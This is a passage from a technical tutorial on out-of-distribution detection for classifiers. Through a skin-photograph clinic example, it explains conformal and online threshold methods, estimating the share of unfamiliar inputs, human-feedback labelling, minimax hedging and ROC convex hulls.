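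The method adds a "joker", which stands for every label not yet seen, to the set unless a test gives enough evidence that the label isn't new. Suppose a clinic has 999 labelled photographs, and 60 conditions appear exactly once. If the next photograph shows a new condition, 61 of the 1,000 photographs show a condition that appears only once. Each photograph is equally likely to have come last, so the p-value for a new condition is $61/1{,}000 = 0.061$. A version that also uses the image can give a smaller p-value when the photograph doesn't resemble a rare condition.

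The sets reach their target coverage if the joker counts as correct for new labels. The clinic doesn't have to state how common new conditions are, because the conditions that appear only once in its data indicate this. But the guarantee fails if new conditions don't keep appearing at the rate the collected data imply, for example because a news story brings in many more of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover pictures of coffee mugs if the training sample could never have contained any. BCOPS can handle both changes, provided the listed conditions look the same as before.

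A clinic may eventually have enough examples of an unlisted disease to add it to the list. Sharma and Tapadiya studied this step in *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) for classifiers that compare images with text descriptions of the labels. Common scores compare each label with an average over the whole list, so adding labels changes the scores of the old ones. Recalibrating every label preserved the coverage guarantee but changed at least one decision about an old label on 53% to 90% of new images, depending on the setting. Their alternative, PrefixCP, scores each label against the list as it was when that label joined, so old decisions never change. It also keeps the guarantee for each class, but its prediction sets are larger than with full recalibration.

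### Streams that drift

When ID inputs drift, an obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold so that the system always flags 5% of recent inputs. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analysed a common way of doing this:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

Here $q_t$ is the threshold, $e_t$ is 1 if the system flags input $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ inputs gives

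$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

As long as the threshold stays within a bounded range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the flagging rate approaches $\alpha$, whatever the inputs are. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies to the combined flagging rate for ID and OOD inputs, so the method has the same drawback as a cap on total rejections. When half the inputs are OOD, the system catches at most a tenth of the OOD inputs.

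Atarmla also calculated how many extra alarms such a system raises when scores rise. If all scores suddenly rise by 0.5 and $\eta = 0.01$, the system raises about $0.5/0.01 = 50$ extra alarms and then returns to its usual rate. If the scores rise by 0.0001 with each input, the alarm rate settles at 6% instead of 5%, however far the scores move.

A fixed reference set avoids this problem but can become outdated. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares a stream with 500 stored scores and notes that harmless drift breaks the exchangeability assumption. The paper doesn't prove that its p-values remain valid given the past when it reuses the reference set, so it calls its false-alarm limits nominal and checks them by experiment.

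Other methods use feedback. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) requires the right answers, and restarts calibration when coverage errors fluctuate more than they should. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) uses feedback after each decision on whether the input was OOD. In an illustration with 20 images, it flagged eight, one of them wrongly, while three older online methods flagged none.

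Feedback can also help limit the OOD acceptance rate. In Yamada and colleagues' method, a person labels every rejected input and a random sample of the accepted ones. Suppose a dermatologist finds 60 OOD photographs among those rejected and four in a random 10% of those accepted. The four represent an estimated 40 accepted OOD photographs, so the estimated OOD acceptance rate is $40/(40+60) = 0.4$. The method adds a safety margin to this estimate and uses the loosest threshold that keeps the total within the limit.

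The guarantee holds at any fixed OOD share, which the clinic doesn't need to know. It assumes that neither $p_I$ nor $p_O$ changes. The proof covers a version that estimates the rate only from inputs collected after the latest update to the score. When the kind of OOD input changes, the rate can exceed the limit until the system has adapted.

The proved margin is also wide. Under the paper's formula, with 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, it takes about 33,000 labelled OOD inputs to bring the margin down to five percentage points, even in the most favourable case. At an OOD share of 1%, a clinic would need to receive about 3.3 million photographs to find that many.

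## What if the cost of each mistake must be counted?

A clinic that wants to minimize total harm, or that has a fixed number of reviewers, can't ignore the OOD share. It can estimate the share and update its rule as the estimate changes. It can also choose a rule whose results are tolerable at every plausible share.

### Estimating the share from the acceptance rate

As shown earlier, an operator who knows both acceptance rates can work out the share from the fraction $a$ of all inputs that the system accepts. In general,

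$$\pi = \frac{\phi - a}{\phi - \rho}.$$

If System A accepts 82% of a stream, the share of unfamiliar inputs is $(0.95-0.82)/(0.95-0.30)$, or 20%. This calculation is the simplest case of the confusion-matrix method. The method measures how often a classifier gives each label to members of each class, then solves a set of linear equations for the class shares that would produce the observed label counts.

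With 10,000 photographs, the sampling error of this estimate is about 0.6 percentage points. Errors in the two acceptance rates distort the estimate more, especially when OOD inputs are rare. If the true ID acceptance rate has fallen to 94% and 1% of photographs are OOD, the formula gives an OOD share of 2.5%.

A new kind of OOD input causes a larger error. Suppose System A accepts 60% of the new kind. If the overall acceptance rate is 82%, the OOD share is $0.13/0.35$, or 37%, but the formula still gives 20% if it uses the old OOD acceptance rate.

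### Estimating it from the scores

The acceptance rate doesn't reflect how far each score is from the threshold. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. The method is a case of expectation maximization, a general way of fitting a model when part of the data is missing (here, the labels of the new inputs).

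Let $\pi_k^{(0)}$ be the share of class $k$ in the training data and $P_0(k \mid x)$ the classifier's probability for that class. Starting from the training shares, the method repeats two steps:

1. For each new input, multiply each class probability by the ratio of the class's current estimated share to its training share, and rescale the results to add up to one.
2. Average these adjusted probabilities over all $N$ new inputs to get the next estimate of the shares.

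In symbols,

$$P_s(k \mid x) = \frac{\frac{\pi_k^{(s)}}{\pi_k^{(0)}}\,P_0(k \mid x)}{\sum_j \frac{\pi_j^{(s)}}{\pi_j^{(0)}}\,P_0(j \mid x)}, \qquad \pi_k^{(s+1)} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N P_s(k \mid x_i).$$

We can try this on the example with four groups of photographs, treating ID and OOD as the two classes. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each, its probability that $x$ is OOD is $g(x)/(1+g(x))$. Suppose 20% of the new photographs are OOD. The estimated OOD share starts at 50%, falls to 31%, 24%, 22% and 21%, then settles at 20%.

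In 2002, Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class and changed the shares in the test data. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the method's average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from the confusion matrix. Adjusting the probabilities with this fairly rough estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, which was most of the possible gain, since the true shares would have given 94.0%.

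The paper also has a test for whether the shares have changed, based on how much better the new shares fit the data than the old ones. The test detected every change in all ten runs and raised no false alarms.

Both estimators assume that each class still looks the way it did in training. In the four-group example, suppose the OOD photographs change to the harder mix from the section on costs, in which most of them look clear or ambiguous. If the OOD share stays at 20% and the clinic keeps using the old $g$, expectation maximization estimates the share at about 3%. The estimate is too low because photographs recognizable as OOD under the old $g$ have become rare.

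### Learning the unseen class at the same time

Later methods use the new inputs to learn what the unseen class looks like. They still need an assumption to make that class's share identifiable, as with any unlabelled mixture.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, let the shares of the listed classes change and add one new class. If each listed class's share is estimated separately and the remainder is assigned to the new class, the errors add up. With 26 skin conditions, overestimating each share by one percentage point would lower the estimated share of unlisted diseases by 26 points.

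The PULSE method uses the separate estimates only to find the relative proportions of the listed classes. It resamples the labelled data to match those proportions, then compares this sample with the unlabelled one to estimate the new class's share. On DermNet, a collection of skin photographs, the estimate was off by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 31.3 for the obvious approach. The new class made up between 22% and 64% of the inputs across the paper's datasets. An error of four points is acceptable for shares of that size, but it would be too large for telling a share of 1% from one of 5%.

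PULSE assumes that each listed class includes some inputs that the new class never produces. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that even normal distributions violate this, since their densities are never zero. It assumes instead that the density of every class, including the new one, equals the density of one listed class times an exponential function of chosen features. POSCOD makes a similar assumption about $g$.

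Their version of expectation maximization estimates the probability that each unlabelled input belongs to each class, including the unseen one. It then refits a standard classifier with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. It also gives confidence intervals for the shares, which a clinic could use as the plausible range when it hedges. The theory behind the intervals requires the unseen class to have a share above zero, so the intervals may be unreliable when OOD inputs are very rare.

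These methods have to train a new model for each batch. *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by applying expectation maximization to the outputs of an existing ID classifier and OOD detector. This is faster, but it depends on how well the existing detector recognizes the new OOD inputs.

### Paying for labels

Human labels can reveal both a change in the share and a new kind of OOD input. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) introduced a scheme that uses labels for the rejected inputs and some of the accepted ones to help keep the OOD acceptance rate under a limit. This scheme changes only the threshold. Yamada and colleagues later extended it to relearn the score as well.

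The OOD share doesn't affect which threshold is best for this purpose, but it does affect how long the system takes to find a safe one. Until then, a person has to label everything. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured the wait in 2024 with simulated scores and a limit of 5%. The last column multiplies the first two:

| OOD share | Inputs before the first safe threshold | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
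| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The system needs about 354 OOD examples at every share. At a share of 1%, it would have to wait for about 35,000 inputs.

When the kind of OOD input changes, old labels become misleading, so the method can use only a window of the most recent labelled OOD inputs. With a smaller window, the method responds to the change sooner but needs a wider safety margin, which keeps the threshold stricter than necessary. If 1% of photographs are OOD, even a window of 5,000 OOD inputs would span 500,000 photographs. Relearning the score can make results worse in the first days after a change. Yamada and colleagues found that their system initially exceeded the limit by more than a system that changed only its threshold, because its score had specialized in the old OOD inputs. It then recovered quickly and accepted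 more ID inputs.

Limiting the OOD acceptance rate doesn't minimize total harm, but the same labels can also be used to estimate the share of OOD inputs. In the earlier example, the dermatologist's labels implied that there were about 100 OOD photographs. If there were 1,000 photographs in total, the share was 10%, give or take two percentage points. This estimate doesn't use an old acceptance rate, so it remains valid for a new kind of OOD input.

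A clinic that can label only a few images may prefer to label the hardest ones. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a physician review at most 5% of a stream of medical images. The system selects images that score just on the ID side of an estimated boundary, where an accepted OOD image is most likely. It stores the reviewed images' features and adjusts the scores of later images that resemble them.

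Across four benchmarks, the reviews lowered the average OOD acceptance rate at 95% ID acceptance from 72.6% to 60.3%. On a set of 40 listed and 158 unlisted skin conditions, the rate fell only from 75.7% to 73.7%. The experiments used the benchmarks' own labels in place of a physician. Images far from the boundary have no chance of review, so the share of OOD images can't be recovered from the labels from review alone, even by reweighting them.

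### Hedging over a range of shares

The expected cost of a fixed rule is $(1-\pi)$ times its average cost on ID inputs plus $\pi$ times its average cost on OOD inputs. This is linear in $\pi$, so over any range of shares it is highest at one end. To find a rule's worst case, we need to check only the lowest and highest plausible shares.

The earlier comparison weighted both kinds of mistake equally, and the lines were $0.05 + 0.25\pi$ for System A and $0.20 - 0.15\pi$ for the stricter System B. With no information about the share $\pi$ of OOD inputs, A's worst case is 0.30, when every input is OOD, and B's is 0.20, when none is.

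Choosing between them at random has a better worst case than either. Suppose the clinic uses A for each photograph with probability $q$ and B otherwise. The average cost is

$$q(0.05+0.25\pi) + (1-q)(0.20-0.15\pi) = 0.20 - 0.15q + (0.40q - 0.15)\,\pi.$$

At $q = 0.375$, the mixture rejects 14.4% of ID inputs and accepts 14.4% of OOD inputs, so the term with $\pi$ disappears and the cost is 0.144 whatever the share of OOD inputs.

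This is a minimax rule, meaning it minimizes the worst-case cost. Saerens and colleagues mention the same idea, using the best rule for the least favourable share, as an alternative to estimating the shares. Here that share is 37.5%, where A and B cost the same. It equals $q$ only by coincidence. At that share every mixture of the two costs 0.144, but only the mixture with $q = 0.375$ has the same cost at other shares.

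A narrower range can make the mixture unnecessary. If the clinic is sure that the share is between 1% and 20%, A has the lower cost at every share in that range, so the clinic should use A. If the range includes shares on both sides of 37.5%, the minimax mixture is the same however wide the range is.

The guarantee can lead to many more mistakes. When 1% of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar, the mixture makes 1,438 mistakes, while A alone makes 525. A clinic could instead limit how many more mistakes it makes than the better of the two systems. If the share could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the clinic would use A about 75% of the time. This mixture makes 897 mistakes at 1% and 1,622 at 50%, in both cases 372 more than the better system at that share.

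Hedging adds less cost when a good intermediate rule exists. In the four-group example with per-input costs of 1, 0.2 and 1, the selector that accepts only the clear photographs has a total cost between 650 and 750 per 10,000 photographs, whatever the share of unfamiliar inputs. At a share of 1%, its cost is only 95 higher than the best selector's, and it avoids the steep rise in that selector's cost when the share jumps to 50%.

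A clinic may also object to random choices, because two patients with identical photographs could get different answers. If A and B are the same detector with different thresholds, an intermediate threshold avoids the randomness and may perform better. For example, a threshold that accepted 88% of ID inputs and 12% of OOD inputs would have a cost of 0.12 whatever the share of OOD inputs.

### The ROC convex hull

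*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) shows which systems are worth keeping when shares and costs are uncertain. It plots each system as a point on the ROC plane. With our two acceptance rates, $\rho$ is on the horizontal axis and $\phi$ is on the vertical one. The ROC convex hull is a boundary stretched over these points from above, like a string pulled tight. Only systems on this boundary can be best for some combination of costs and shares.

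Suppose System D accepts 85% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs. The line from B to A has an ID acceptance rate of 89% where the OOD acceptance rate is 20%, so D is below the hull. A clinic can discard D without knowing the share of OOD inputs or the cost of each mistake.

To choose among the remaining systems, it draws lines that connect points of equal cost. If rejecting an ID input costs $C_{rej}$ and accepting an OOD input costs $C_{out}$, the slope of these lines is

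$$\frac{C_{out}}{C_{rej}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The best system is the one where the highest such line touches the hull. With equal costs and a share of 37.5%, the slope is 0.6, which is also the slope from B to A, so the two systems tie. A range of shares gives a range of slopes. If lines with those slopes all touch the hull at the same system, the clinic doesn't need to know the share more precisely. It may be uncommon for one system to be best under all possible conditions. Of ten datasets that Provost and Fawcett had examined with Ron Kohavi, only one had a single classifier that was best throughout.

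The paper also proves that a random choice between two neighbouring systems can reach any point on the line between them. This helps a clinic with a fixed review capacity. Suppose 10,000 photographs arrive, dermatologists can review 2,000, and the system has to accept the rest. The aim is to catch as many OOD photographs as possible:

| OOD share | A rejects | B rejects | Best mixture within 2,000 reviews | OOD photographs caught |
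|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 565 | 2,075 | 95% B, 5% A | 94 of 100 |
| 10% | 1,150 | 2,750 | 53% B, 47% A | 833 of 1,000 |
| 50% | 3,750 | 5,750 | 53% A, 47% accept everything | 1,867 of 5,000 |

The operator can find these mixtures by moving along the hull until the number of rejections reaches 2,000, without estimating the share. Provost and Fawcett describe this as turning a single knob in response to feedback.

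The method assumes two classes and accurate estimates of both acceptance rates. For SCOD, the two-class plot leaves out wrong labels on accepted ID inputs. To include them, we can plot each system's average cost per ID input against its average cost per OOD input and use the lower boundary of the points instead.

The assumption that the measured rates are accurate is harder to satisfy. In 2006, Landgrebe and colleagues used ROC analysis to choose both a model and a rejection threshold for problems in which new outlier classes can appear or the available outliers are a poor sample. In those problems, the measured OOD acceptance rate applies only to the outliers used to measure it. A new kind of outlier can move every point on the plot to the right, some further than others, and hedging over the share of unfamiliar inputs doesn't protect against this.

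### Choosing between estimates, hedges and fixed weights

To compare the approaches, suppose a clinic uses A while the share is 1%. One version of the clinic applies the acceptance-rate formula and switches to B if the estimate exceeds 37.5%. Another uses the minimax mixture. A third puts equal weights on the two error rates, which always selects B, because B's error rates add up to 0.25 and A's to 0.35. In the last row below, A accepts 60% of a new kind of OOD input and B accepts 25%. The table shows mistakes per 10,000 photographs once the estimate has caught up:

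| Situation | Estimate, then choose | Minimax mixture | Equal rate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% OOD | 525 | 1,438 | 1,985 |
| 50% OOD, known kind | 1,250 | 1,438 | 1,250 |
| 50% OOD, new kind | 3,250 | 2,625 | 2,250 |

Estimating the share works best as long as the acceptance rates stay the same. In the last row, A accepts 77.5% of the photographs, from which the formula gives an estimated share of 27%. The clinic therefore keeps using A when it should switch to B. The other two approaches also make more mistakes than before, but they don't depend on the wrong estimate. Equal rate weights do best in this row only because they lead to B, which happens to be the better system. If they had led to A, the clinic using them would also make 3,250 mistakes.

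All three approaches need the two acceptance rates. Estimating the share also needs enough recent inputs, and hedging needs a plausible range for the share. Fixed rate weights need neither recent inputs nor a range, but someone has to choose the weights, and a poor choice increases the expected loss on every input for as long as the system runs.

The delay in estimating matters little unless the share changes often. About 1,000 photographs are enough to tell a share of 50% from one of 37.5%. If the share jumps from 1% to 50% and the clinic keeps using A for another 1,000 photographs, it makes about 50 extra mistakes. Keeping B for 1,000 photographs after the share falls back to 1% adds about 146. If the share keeps alternating between these two values, estimating still leads to fewer mistakes than the minimax mixture when the share stays at each value for more than about 1,800 photographs.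 A busy app might receive that many in a few hours, but a small clinic could need weeks.

Labels can prevent the failure in the last row of the table. If the share were 27% and the acceptance rate hadn't changed, about 10 in every 100 accepted photographs would be OOD. A dermatologist who checked 100 randomly chosen accepted photographs would instead find about 39 OOD ones. That difference is large enough to show that the acceptance rate has changed and that the clinic shouldn't trust the formula until it has measured the rate again.
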